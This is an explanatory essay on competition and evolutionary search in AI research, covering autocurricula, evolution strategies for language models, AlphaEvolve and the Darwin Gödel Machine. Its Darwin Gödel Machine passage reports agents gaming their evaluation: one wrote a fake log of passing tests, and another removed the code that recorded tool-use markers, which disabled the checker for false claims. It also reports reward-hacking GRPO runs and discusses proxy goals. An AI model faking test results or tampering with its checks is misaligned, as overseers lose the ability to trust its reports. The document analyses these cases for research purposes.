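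They also thought that the game would probably never produce a seventh strategy. Agents can use boxes and ramps in only so many ways, however good the opponent is. Even riding on boxes depended on a quirk of the simulation that let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. Competing agents learn whatever works in their environment, including ways to exploit mistakes in the program.

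### Changing the game as well as the opponent

An obvious reply is to build a larger world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, which generates landscapes, objects and games. It builds each player's goal from a few relations, such as being near something, seeing it, holding it or standing on it. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. More complicated goals join several relations with "and" and "or". Some games are purely competitive, some are purely cooperative, and many mix the two. Each agent receives its own goal as an input and earns a point for every time step in which that goal is met, up to 900 points.

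Most random combinations are either too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything. The training program therefore accepted a task only if the agent rarely scored highly on it but usually did better than random moves, and if random moves scored poorly. Several agents trained at once. When one clearly outperformed another across the range of tasks, the program replaced the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and slightly changed the copy's training settings. These settings included the thresholds for accepting tasks, so an evolutionary search adjusted the curriculum while gradient training adjusted the agents. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

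DeepMind tested the agents on 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each with seven different sets of fellow players, for a total of 11,746 tasks not used in training. It also tested them on another 42 tasks written by hand, including capture the flag. The final agent scored on every test level that a human could solve. It often experimented until it had met its goal and then stopped. About 30 minutes of extra training on a new task could greatly improve its performance, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely.

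Scoring is a low bar, since an agent needs only one point out of a possible 900. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally applicable rather than optimal for any particular task. All the tasks combine a short list of relations with objects of four shapes and three colours, so the agent is general only within a rather narrow range of tasks.

XLand is also weaker evidence for competition than it may appear, because opponents supplied only some of the new challenges, and a task generator designed by people supplied many of the others. When the mix of training tasks stayed fixed, the agents did not learn well, even though the tasks included opponents. Choosing tasks to suit each agent's current ability made a particularly large difference.

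### Arms races that go round in circles

Competition can also continue indefinitely without producing progress. Leibo and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors as an example. If most of a population plays rock, selection favours paper, then scissors, and then rock again. Every change is an improvement against the current opponents, but the population ends up where it started. Agents that forget can get stuck in the same way. If all the hiders build shelters for long enough, the seekers may lose the ability to chase, and running away will work again.

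The usual remedy is to make agents compete against older opponents as well as current ones. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Digital Red Queen* using Core War, a game from 1984. Small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make each other crash. They can copy themselves, search for opponents or overwrite an opponent's code with an instruction that stops it.

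The researchers, who work at MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI, had a language model write and modify the warriors. At every moment of a battle, the surviving warriors split a fixed number of points. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5, so the scoring rewards both staying alive and eliminating the opponent.

The first experiment used 294 warriors written by people and had no arms race. For each warrior, a separate search of 1,000 steps looked for a program that could beat it.

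| Programs | Result against the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One program from a single attempt by the language model | beats 1.7% on average |
| A set of programs from best-of-eight sampling | together beat 22.1% |
| The specialists, one evolved for each human warrior | together beat 89.1%, or beat or tie with 96.3% |
| A single specialist | beats or ties with 27.9% on average |

The 89.1% figure counts a human warrior as beaten if at least one of the 294 programs can beat it. The 27.9% figure is a better guide to the ability of a single program, although it includes ties. Most specialists had learned to beat a particular opponent and could do little else.

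In the second experiment, the researchers looked for generalists. Each of 96 runs started with one human-written warrior. The search evolved a program to beat it, then another to do well against both, and so on. After each round, the researchers tested the new champion against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with a larger share of these warriors, although the search never trained on the collection as a whole. One champion beat 80% of them and tied with another 4%, but the researchers chose it as a strong example, not a typical one.

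Playing against past champions also prevented most of the circling. Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of three warriors, in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. They found 77% fewer cycles when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions than when it faced only the latest one.

However, this remedy weakens the arms race. The newest opponent is one of two for the third warrior in a run, but only one of ten for the eleventh. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the target changes less and less over time. Their older warriors also never respond to the new ones. Sakana AI suggests on its *Digital Red Queen* web page letting many warriors evolve at the same time, which would be closer to what happens in nature.

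### Settling into one style

As the rounds went on, warriors from separate runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well or badly against, even though their code remained as varied as before. Sakana AI compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately. The effect was weak and visible only across many runs. On the researchers' best-fitting curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

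It may be a good sign if different runs find the same broadly effective strategy, but an autocurriculum needs agents to keep surprising each other, which they rarely do once they have settled on one style. Leibo and colleagues expect agents to converge like this in games with few possible strategies, where play should approach an equilibrium in which no player gains by changing strategy. They are more hopeful about games like chess and Go, which have so many strategies that self-play seems able to keep finding new ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for instance, came to favour certain chess openings during training and later dropped them.

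Kumar and colleagues preserved variety by dividing warriors into types, according to how many processes they started and how much of the memory they used. A new warrior had to beat only the best of its own type to stay in the search. This human-designed rule sheltered weaker programs from stronger ones of other types. When the researchers put all the warriors into a single group, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

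### Does the skill help outside the game?

A Core War program of at most 100 instructions can become good at the game without becoming good at anything else. Language models can be tested for wider effects, because they can play a game and then answer questions about mathematics or science. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' *SPIRAL* (2025), models played three simple games against themselves: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a very small version of poker), and a negotiation game. One player's gain was always the other's loss, and the model received the result only at the end of each game.

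The researchers then gave the models eight tests, mostly in mathematics but also in science and general knowledge. The models had not trained on any problems of that kind.

| Model | Average score before | Average score after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
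| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

These gains extend to tasks much further from the original game than the hide-and-seek agents' gains did. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4%, while training it to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised it only to 39.7%. Liu and colleagues think the games teach habits that are useful elsewhere. They used another language model to look for such habits, and it identified case-by-case reasoning in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics answers late in training. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of the games but only 28% of the answers.

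But the models may already have had these abilities, and the games may just have taught the models to use them. The three models with large gains were base models, which have not been through the usual training to follow instructions. The other two had received further training beforehand and gained little. The game results also fit this explanation. Against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won an average of 18.7% of its matches across six games, and the self-play model won 59.5%. An ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without this self-play. In a dice game that was not part of the training, the base model won 0.2% of its matches and the instruction-tuned model won 97.6%, so much of the improvement in that game probably came from learning to respond sensibly.

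Liu and colleagues reply that the improving opponent mattered. The model's performance collapsed when it trained against an opponent that moved at random. Against fixed language models, it improved at first, then levelled off once it had found their weaknesses. These results are good evidence that the choice of opponent matters, but they do not show whether the model gained a new ability or started using one it already had.

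They also cite the self-play model's win rate against its own recent versions, which stayed between 50% and 52%, as a sign that it kept facing a suitable challenge. A model that had stopped learning or was cycling through the same strategies would also win about half of those games. The scores on outside tests are much better evidence of progress.

Competition also damaged reasoning under some conditions. Some roles in a game have an advantage, such as the first player in noughts and crosses, and the training method had to correct for this. Without the correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only answers, and their average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

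### Paying for a rich enough world

Opponents can supply a sequence of tasks, but someone still has to build the world in which they compete. Even in the small world of hide-and-seek, training took a lot of computation. In one timing test, agents with just 1.6 million weights needed 132 million games, or almost 32 billion time steps, to discover the defence against ramps. This took 34 hours on OpenAI's computers. When the researchers used much smaller batches of experience for each update, the agents never discovered this defence. When the researchers varied the starting layout less, fewer of the six strategies appeared.

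Simulating a world in which agents had reason to develop science or language would take far more compute, and nobody knows how much more. Estimates of the compute needed to rerun evolution have the same gap, since they leave out most of the environment. An autocurriculum could reduce the number of tests that people have to write, but they still wouldn't know how detailed the world must be.

Core War's simulated computer takes little computing power to run and can in principle carry out any computation, so the rules put no obvious limit on how complex a warrior's strategy could be. But the warriors never encounter physical objects, people or language. Language games save computation by starting with models that have already learned about the world from human writing. This makes useful results more likely, but those results are weaker evidence that competition could produce general intelligence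 from scratch.

Leibo and colleagues also asked whether autocurricula would generate enough variety, and answered "Perhaps not". Other animals compete too, but they have not developed science. The researchers suggest that humans have because their exceptionally long cultural memory lets them build on old discoveries instead of repeatedly losing and rediscovering them. On this view, competition needs some way to store what earlier generations have learned. Human writing stores a much wider range of skills than a list of past champions in a game.

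### Intelligence as a property of groups

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the social side of this argument much further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. In their view, intelligence has always grown through groups. Primates that lived in larger groups became more intelligent, language let people build on each other's knowledge, and writing and institutions extended cooperation across generations. They expect the next increase to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, competing and checking each other. They think it is almost certainly wrong to expect a single artificial mind to improve itself until it surpasses everyone.

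They cite as current evidence their own study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They report that these models reason in something like a debate among several points of view, and that strengthening this debate improves accuracy on hard problems. When researchers rewarded other models only for correct answers, the same style of reasoning became more common. This resembles Ngo's prediction, since nobody had rewarded the debate itself.

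However, the voices in such a debate all belong to one network and share its reward. None of them reproduces or dies out according to how well it argues, so the study is better evidence for the value of disagreement than for competitive selection. The networks also learned from a vast amount of human writing, which contains many arguments they could imitate. The historical examples depended at least as much on cooperation and shared memory as on rivalry.

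Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) makes a more modest forecast in *Import AI 440*. After discussing the Core War results, he expects broad competitive pressure to improve AI systems, alongside the work of human developers and possibly of AI systems themselves. His forecast requires competition only to improve systems that people have already built in other ways, not to create general intelligence.

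If Evans and colleagues are right, a society of agents could also become far more capable without any one of them doing so. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. An attempt to evolve a single agent with human-level intelligence might instead produce many limited specialists that work better together than any of them could alone.

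## Evolutionary search compared with gradient training

Opponents can keep making a task harder, but some procedure has to change the agent in response. In hide-and-seek, XLand and the language-model games, gradient training made nearly all of those changes. Selection improved the Core War programs, but a language model trained with gradients wrote them. Researchers prefer gradient training for large networks mainly because selection gets little information from each round of trials.

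### Ten bits against seven billion directions

An evolutionary search that tests 1,024 candidates and keeps only the best gets at most 10 bits of information from that selection, because ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the winner (log₂ 1,024 = 10). Doubling the population doubles the number of tests but raises this limit by only one bit.

The gradient for a network with seven billion weights contains seven billion numbers, each giving the direction to move one weight and how much the score depends on it. Backpropagation computes these numbers by working backwards through the network from its output. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, estimated that skipping this step saves about two thirds of the computation, so a full gradient takes about as much computation as three ordinary trials. Getting the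 same numbers by changing one weight at a time would take seven billion trials.

The comparison is a little unfair to selection. A search that uses the complete ranking of its 1,024 candidates, not just the winner, can get up to about 8,800 bits. A gradient is also only as informative as the feedback used to compute it. When a language model learns to predict text, every token gives it the right answer. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for what it does, the model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its final answer was correct, which is at most one bit, however many weights the gradient then adjusts. Gradient training should therefore have a huge advantage when learning from text and a smaller one when learning from final results, and recent experiments roughly fit this.

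### How evolution strategies work

Evolution strategies are a family of methods that use the scores of all the candidates. The version that Salimans and colleagues used at OpenAI starts with one parent network, makes many copies with random changes, and moves the parent towards the copies that scored well:

ĝ = (1/(Nσ)) × Σᵢ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

θ ← θ + αĝ

- θ is the list of the parent's weights.
- N is the number of copies, and *i* runs from 1 to N.
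- εᵢ is the noise for copy *i*: one random number per weight, from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- σ sets the size of the random changes.
- F is the score of a network with the given weights.
- ĝ is the estimated gradient, and α sets how far the parent moves along it.

In an invented example, a network has two weights and the score F = 10 + 2w₁ − w₂. Both weights start at zero, σ is 0.1, and the noise happens to be perfectly balanced.

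| Copy | Noise | Score | Score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 10.1 | (10.1, 10.1) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 10.3 | (10.3, −10.3) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 9.7 | (−9.7, 9.7) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | 9.9 | (−9.9, −9.9) |

The last column adds up to (0.8, −0.4). Dividing by Nσ = 0.4 gives (2, −1), which equals the gradient. The search doesn't require the formula for the score, so it also works when no gradient exists, such as when the score is a count of games won.

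Four copies can cover every combination of signs for two weights, but no feasible number can do so for billions. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, worked out the consequence for a version that standardizes the scores in each round. If the score changes linearly with the weights, the average update moves a distance α in the useful direction. It also moves about α√((*d* − 1)/N) in directions that have nothing to do with the score, where *d* is the number of weights. With seven billion weights, this gives:

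| Copies per update | Useless movement for each unit of useful movement |
|---|---|
| 30 | 15,000 |
| 1,024 | 2,600 |
| 1,048,576 | 82 |
| 7 billion | 1 |

This was one reason to expect evolution strategies to fail on large networks. In 2017, Salimans and colleagues tested an evolution strategy on far smaller networks, using up to 1,440 parallel workers. It beat a standard gradient-based method on 23 Atari games and lost on 28, and it generally needed three to ten times as much experience to match that method's final performance.

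They also identified long tasks with delayed rewards as a situation that favours evolution. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries out random actions, and the noise in its gradient estimate grows with the number of actions between the start of a task and the reward. Evolution strategies make all their random changes before the task begins, so their noise doesn't depend on the task's length. They would therefore suit an agent whose only reward is for surviving to the end of a long simulated life.

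### Why thirty copies can be enough

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted every weight of seven language models, each with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies of the model per update. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points.

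Dailey and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles. For much of the training, all 30 copies did worse than their parent, yet the parent kept improving.

The noise formula helps to explain how. With their settings (σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005), each copy lies about 84 units from the parent, almost all of it in useless directions. Averaging cancels most of this, so the parent moves only about 7.6 units. If the damage grows with the square of the distance, the parent's damage is about 120 times smaller than a typical copy's. Useful movement shrinks much less. A copy typically moves 0.001 in the useful direction, either forwards or backwards, while the parent moves 0.0005 forwards. All the copies also lie at almost the same distance from the parent, so the damage affects them about equally and mostly cancels out when they are compared.

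The researchers also tried moving the parent toward only the best copy, scaling the step down to the usual size. The model still improved, but much less than when all 30 copies influenced the step. With much smaller random changes, more copies beat the parent, but training progressed more slowly because noise obscured the differences between the copies.

The number of weights also overstates how hard the problem is. Salimans and colleagues point out that giving a simple model a duplicate of each input doubles its weights without making the task harder. The difficulty depends on how many independent directions affect the score, and a language model that has already learned from text may have many good solutions close to its current weights. Ba, Zheng and colleagues found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) that bigger models needed fewer copies. Using 16 copies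 instead of 64 lowered the score on school mathematics problems by about 3.5 percentage points for a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.3 for a model with three billion.

Evolution strategies differ from ordinary evolution because the altered copies of a model leave no descendants, and none of them has to be better than its parent. The method is closer to a noisy way of estimating a gradient, so its success with large models is weak evidence that selection among separate agents would work at that scale.

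### Does it beat reinforcement learning?

Evolution strategies are usually compared with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to the same question and gradient training makes the better ones more likely. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by an average of 21.4 points, compared with 36.4 for evolution strategies. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with Qiu's code for evolution strategies and a different implementation of GRPO.

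| Model | Study | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Abdi and colleagues found GRPO ahead of evolution strategies in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks, usually by about four points or less. Their results differ from those of Qiu and colleagues much more for GRPO than for evolution strategies. This suggests that Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO poorly, although they had searched for good settings for each model.

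Ba and colleagues matched the computation and measured two things: how often a single answer was right, and how often at least one of 32 answers was. For a Llama model with three billion weights, the averages over six tests were:

| Training | One answer | At least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 78.6% |
| GRPO | 47.1% | 77.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 45.9% | 80.4% |

GRPO seems to make the model concentrate on a few approaches it already favours, while evolution strategies keep more variety. That variety doesn't always improve results. On a Qwen model with seven billion weights, evolution strategies slightly lowered single-answer accuracy, from 60.1% to 59.6%.

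The studies also disagree about side effects. Abdi and colleagues evolved a model on Countdown and found that its score on an older common-sense test kept falling long after it had stopped improving at Countdown, eventually by about 10%. GRPO caused no such decline, and its weights drifted only about a thousandth as far. Ba and colleagues measured a drift 41 to 44 times that of GRPO but found abilities outside the training task mostly intact. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting to a small training set. Large drift with little effect would be expected from the noise formula, since most of the movement is in useless directions.

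Qiu and colleagues also claim that evolution strategies are less prone to cheating. They rewarded a model only for giving answers of about the right length. Some GRPO runs learned to produce short strings of nonsense symbols, while the evolved models did not. They argue this is because evolution strategies reward weights whose neighbours also do well, and so would not favour a trick that works only for one exact set of weights. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one model on one simple task, and adding a penalty for departing from the original model also stopped GRPO from cheating.

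### A million copies, and learning from scratch

Storing a random number for every weight of every copy takes a lot of memory. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reduces this by multiplying two much smaller sets of random numbers to produce the noise for each layer. A layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights then needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of almost 17 million. At large population sizes, this made training billion-weight models about a hundred times faster. The shortcut reduces accuracy only slightly. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) calculates that, for layers of this width, it adds 0.098% to the variance of the estimate under a simple model of the score.

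On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% accuracy this way, compared with 23% for GRPO on the same hardware in the same time. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a model with 14 billion weights for 12 hours on 32 graphics processors (GPUs), which raised its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, from 13% to 30%. They couldn't compare this result with GRPO because GRPO needed too much memory.

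All these models had already learned from text by gradient training. Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from random weights without gradients, using up to 1,048,576 copies. It needed 3.40 bits to predict each byte of new text, while a comparable network of a different design, trained with plain gradient descent, needed 3.58. Lower is better, and the best language models need less than one bit per byte.

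The run with the most copies is a real achievement for evolution from scratch, but it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the gradient-trained network. Gradient training needs far less compute when a gradient is available and every token of text provides feedback. Small populations, which work well for adjusting a finished model, did much worse here.

### AI-generating algorithms

Evolution may be better suited to finding a way of learning than to setting weights. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. The genome can't list the strength of each connection, so evolution must have found a more compact recipe for a brain that learns. A search that gains a few bits of information per generation is more likely to find a short recipe than a long list of weights.

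Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, gives the fullest version of this idea. Clune contrasts two paths to general AI. On the "manual" path, researchers discover the components of intelligence one at a time and hope that someone will eventually fit them together. On the other, they build an AI-generating algorithm, which learns how to produce general AI by itself. It has three parts, or "pillars":

1. It searches for network architectures.
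2. It searches for the learning algorithms that the networks use.
3. It generates the environments in which they learn.

The search has an outer loop that tries out ways of learning and an inner loop in which each agent learns. Clune's proposal depends on a search being better than people at design, and Clune points to a trend in machine learning of learned solutions replacing hand-made ones. The proposal doesn't require evolution to set weights better than gradient training does, because the inner loop can use gradients.

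Clune thought either path might lead to general intelligence first. The manual path has since gone faster than his description might suggest, because researchers didn't have to find and combine hundreds of separate parts. A few hand-designed components, trained on enormous amounts of text, produced quite general abilities. But people still choose the architectures, learning algorithms and most of the training tasks, and a search could take over many of those choices.

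### AlphaEvolve: a language model in place of mutation

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, uses a language model to rewrite the better candidates instead of changing them at random. A person starts the search with instructions, a first program and an evaluator, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. The system then adds the best new programs that work correctly to a database of possible parents.

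If the database kept only the top scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. AlphaEvolve can avoid this by running separate populations ("islands"), or by grouping programs by features such as length and keeping the best in each group, much as warriors in Core War are divided into types.

Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. In the gradient training of Google's Gemini models, it sped up an important calculation by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

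Setting up such a search can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Much of their knowledge went into the evaluator, which the search can't change. The method doesn't depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

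### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In AlphaEvolve, the program that improves is separate from the system that improves it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune helped to create, is an attempt to combine the two. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

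*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. The system chooses parents from an archive of earlier agents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agents on programming tasks, adds those that still work to the archive and discards the rest. A weak agent can stay in the archive and later have a strong descendant.

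After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, but the agents gained better tools for viewing and editing files, for example, and began making several attempts at a problem and choosing among them. Two comparison versions improved less. One always built on the latest agent instead of using an archive, and the other used the original agent to make every change.

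Some agents also found ways to raise their scores without doing the task. One agent claimed to have run tests and wrote a fake log in which they all passed. The researchers then asked the system to reduce such false claims. A checker used special markers in each agent's records to tell whether it had really used a tool. One agent removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checker could then no longer detect false claims and gave the agent a perfect score.

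The agent need not have intended to deceive anyone. Disabling a check raises the score as effectively as solving the problem, so selection on the score favours both. The agent could cheat this way because it could edit the code that produced the evidence, whereas the models in Qiu and colleagues' experiment could change only their answers. People discovered the cheat by reading the agent's changes, which would be harder if a system made thousands of changes a day.

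Later systems relax some of the original's limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's value from its descendants, since an agent that scores well may still be bad at producing improved versions of itself. The original used fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) points to Hyperagents, a successor that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to modify itself. The agents in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) share their experience, so one lineage can use another's discoveries.

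At least one company, Sakana AI, has made evolution central to its research. Founded in Tokyo in 2023, it worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Core War study. It has also used evolutionary search to find good ways of merging existing language models, but other developers had trained those models with gradients.

### The case for open-ended search

Supporters of open-ended search think that pursuing a fixed objective can prevent a search from reaching it. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman made this case in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. If a robot in a maze gets a higher score the closer it is to the exit, it may drive into a dead end next to the exit and stay there, because every way out lowers its score. A search that rewards reaching new places will eventually leave the dead end. Stanley and Lehman argue that ambitious goals usually pose the same problem, because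 the steps that lead to them don't look like progress at the time. Biological evolution produced intelligence without aiming at it, and selecting microbes for mathematical ability would have made little progress.

The archive results support part of this argument. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better when it could return to earlier agents. But it still evaluated agents by their scores on a fixed set of programming tasks, and AlphaEvolve's evaluator is also fixed. These systems show that variety helps a search reach a given target, but they provide little evidence about what a search without a target would find.

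Without a target, the search also needs a way to tell which novelties are interesting, because a robot can drive into a wall in endless new ways. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* mentions OMNI, a system designed to match what people find interesting. If a language model makes that judgement, the search again depends on what gradient training has extracted from human writing.

### Evolution as an added layer

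Critics of evolutionary search can point out that the strongest AI systems of 2026 came from gradient training on human data followed by reinforcement learning. Evolution has mostly adjusted finished models or improved the code around them. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both start with a language model that can already program, and people decide what counts as success.

The evolutionary part is still useful if selection achieves more than the same language model would with the same number of independent attempts. The Core War study came close to testing this, and evolution did much better than plain sampling, but it also had far more attempts. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides better evidence, because it did worse without its archive even though the language model and the tasks stayed the same. Selection and a varied archive can clearly add something to a capable model, which supports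 Clune's hope that searches will take over more of the design work, perhaps including the design of learning algorithms.

These systems are weak evidence that evolution is a separate path to general intelligence. Supporters would need to show a population that starts from random weights, learns from its world and its rivals instead of human text, and keeps gaining general skills as computation increases. Sarkar and colleagues' small language model meets only the first of these conditions, since it learned from human text and had no rivals. The simulated ecosystems with tens of thousands of agents come closer, but they have produced foraging and predation, not reasoning. More computation might change that, but the amount needed to rerun biological evolution is so uncertain that nobody can say how much would be enough.

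Hybrids are also a poor substitute for such a population in research on goals. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine gets most of its tendencies from a language model that the search never alters. If the agent cared about honesty, or about passing tests, that might come from the model's original training, so the experiment would reveal little about the goals that selection produces.

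## What selection determines about an agent's goals

Even if researchers had a population that started from random weights and learned only from its world and its rivals, selection would determine only part of what its agents wanted. It could not distinguish the forager that steers towards food from the one that steers towards green squares, because the two behaved identically. Usually, though, two goals will lead to slightly different behaviour, and then the size of the difference matters.

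### When two goals do almost equally well

The Price equation, which earlier split the foragers' improvement into selection and imperfect copying, has a simpler form when copying is perfect:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

- z is the trait of interest, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from one generation to the next.
- w is an agent's fitness, counted in copies, and w̄ is the average fitness.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and zero if there is no such tendency.

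Suppose that of 100 agents, 60 want food and 40 want the approval of other agents, who reward them with food. Let z be 1 for an agent that wants food and 0 for one that wants approval, so the average of z is 0.6. Let w be the number of copies an agent leaves. If both kinds leave one copy on average, the average of w × z is also 0.6. The covariance of w and z is then 0.6 − 1 × 0.6 = 0, so selection doesn't change the share of each kind.

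Chance still changes the share of agents with each goal. If each of the next 100 agents is a copy of a randomly chosen parent, the share that wants food typically shifts by about five percentage points in a single generation (√(0.6 × 0.4/100) ≈ 0.049). Eventually one of the goals disappears. The chance that a goal is the one left equals its starting share, which is 60% for food and 40% for approval. If only approval were left, someone studying the population might look for an advantage that it gave, even though it gave none.

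Now suppose that in 1% of episodes nobody is around to give approval, and that this lowers the approval seekers' fitness by 10% in those episodes. Averaged over all episodes, the food seekers have a fitness advantage of 0.1%. The covariance is 0.6 − 0.9996 × 0.6 = 0.00024, so selection raises their share by about 0.024 percentage points per generation, while chance moves it by about 200 times as much.

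By a standard formula from population genetics, the food seekers eventually take over with probability (1 − e^(−2Nsp))/(1 − e^(−2Ns)), where N is the population size, s is their advantage and p is their starting share.

| Agents | Advantage | Probability that food seekers take over |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 60% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | more than 99.99% |
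| 100 | 5% | 99.8% |

Selection has more influence in a larger population, but it is still slow. With an advantage of 0.1%, the food seekers need about 4,200 generations to grow from 60% to 99% of the population, even if chance plays no part. In the last row, nobody gives approval in half of the episodes instead of 1%. Selection then determines which goal prevails even among 100 agents, because situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior are no longer rare.

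An experiment with language models contains a near-perfect tie of this kind. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had four models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, a player always gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. Each model wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes: aggressive, cooperative and neutral. A simulation then started with four agents of each attitude. More successful agents were more likely to be copied, and the copies replaced other agents until all 12 shared one attitude.

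With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the most direct prompt, the cooperative and neutral strategies cooperated with each other and among themselves at least 99% of the time, so they earned almost the same. The aggressive attitude took over in 2% of 500 runs, and the cooperative and neutral attitudes in 49% each. Selection almost always removed the aggressive agents, but which of the other two attitudes survived was decided mostly by chance.

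### Traits that spread without helping

A trait can also correlate with fitness without contributing to it. In the simulated market that charged language-model agents for each token, wrong answers carried no charge, yet accuracy collapsed. Across 1,751 agents, Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between an agent's accuracy and how much it wrote. The correlation was still 0.78 in the runs without selection. It came from the underlying language model, which does better at arithmetic when it writes out its working. Selection for short answers therefore favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and accuracy fell along with length.

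The same experiment shows how much chance can affect a small population. In the runs that removed agents at random, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding prompts still had descendants after 25 rounds. In the runs that charged for tokens, the average was 1.3, and in eight of those ten runs every survivor descended from a single founder. Any other peculiarity of that founder's prompt could have spread too, even if it didn't save tokens.

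Goals could also spread this way. If a taste for exploring tends to come with good navigation in a certain kind of network, selection for navigation will also produce explorers. Which goals accompany which skills depends on how the agents are built, and no one can infer this from their scores.

### Did evolution fail with humans?

Humans are the usual example of proxy goals. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness in their ancestors, meaning the spread of an organism's genes through its own offspring and its relatives'. But people want food, sex, friendship and much else, and hardly anyone tries to maximize copies of their genes. For most of human history this made little difference, because people who pursued these things tended to leave descendants. Contraception then let people have sex without having children, and enormous numbers of them began using it.

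Some people who worry about advanced AI think this failure could happen again. They argue that evolution selected for one exact criterion over an immense span of time and never produced an animal that wanted to meet it. When humans came to understand genes, they kept their old desires and found new ways to satisfy them, rather than starting to eat and fall in love for the sake of their genes. Developers might likewise score their agents perfectly and still end up with agents that care about something else.

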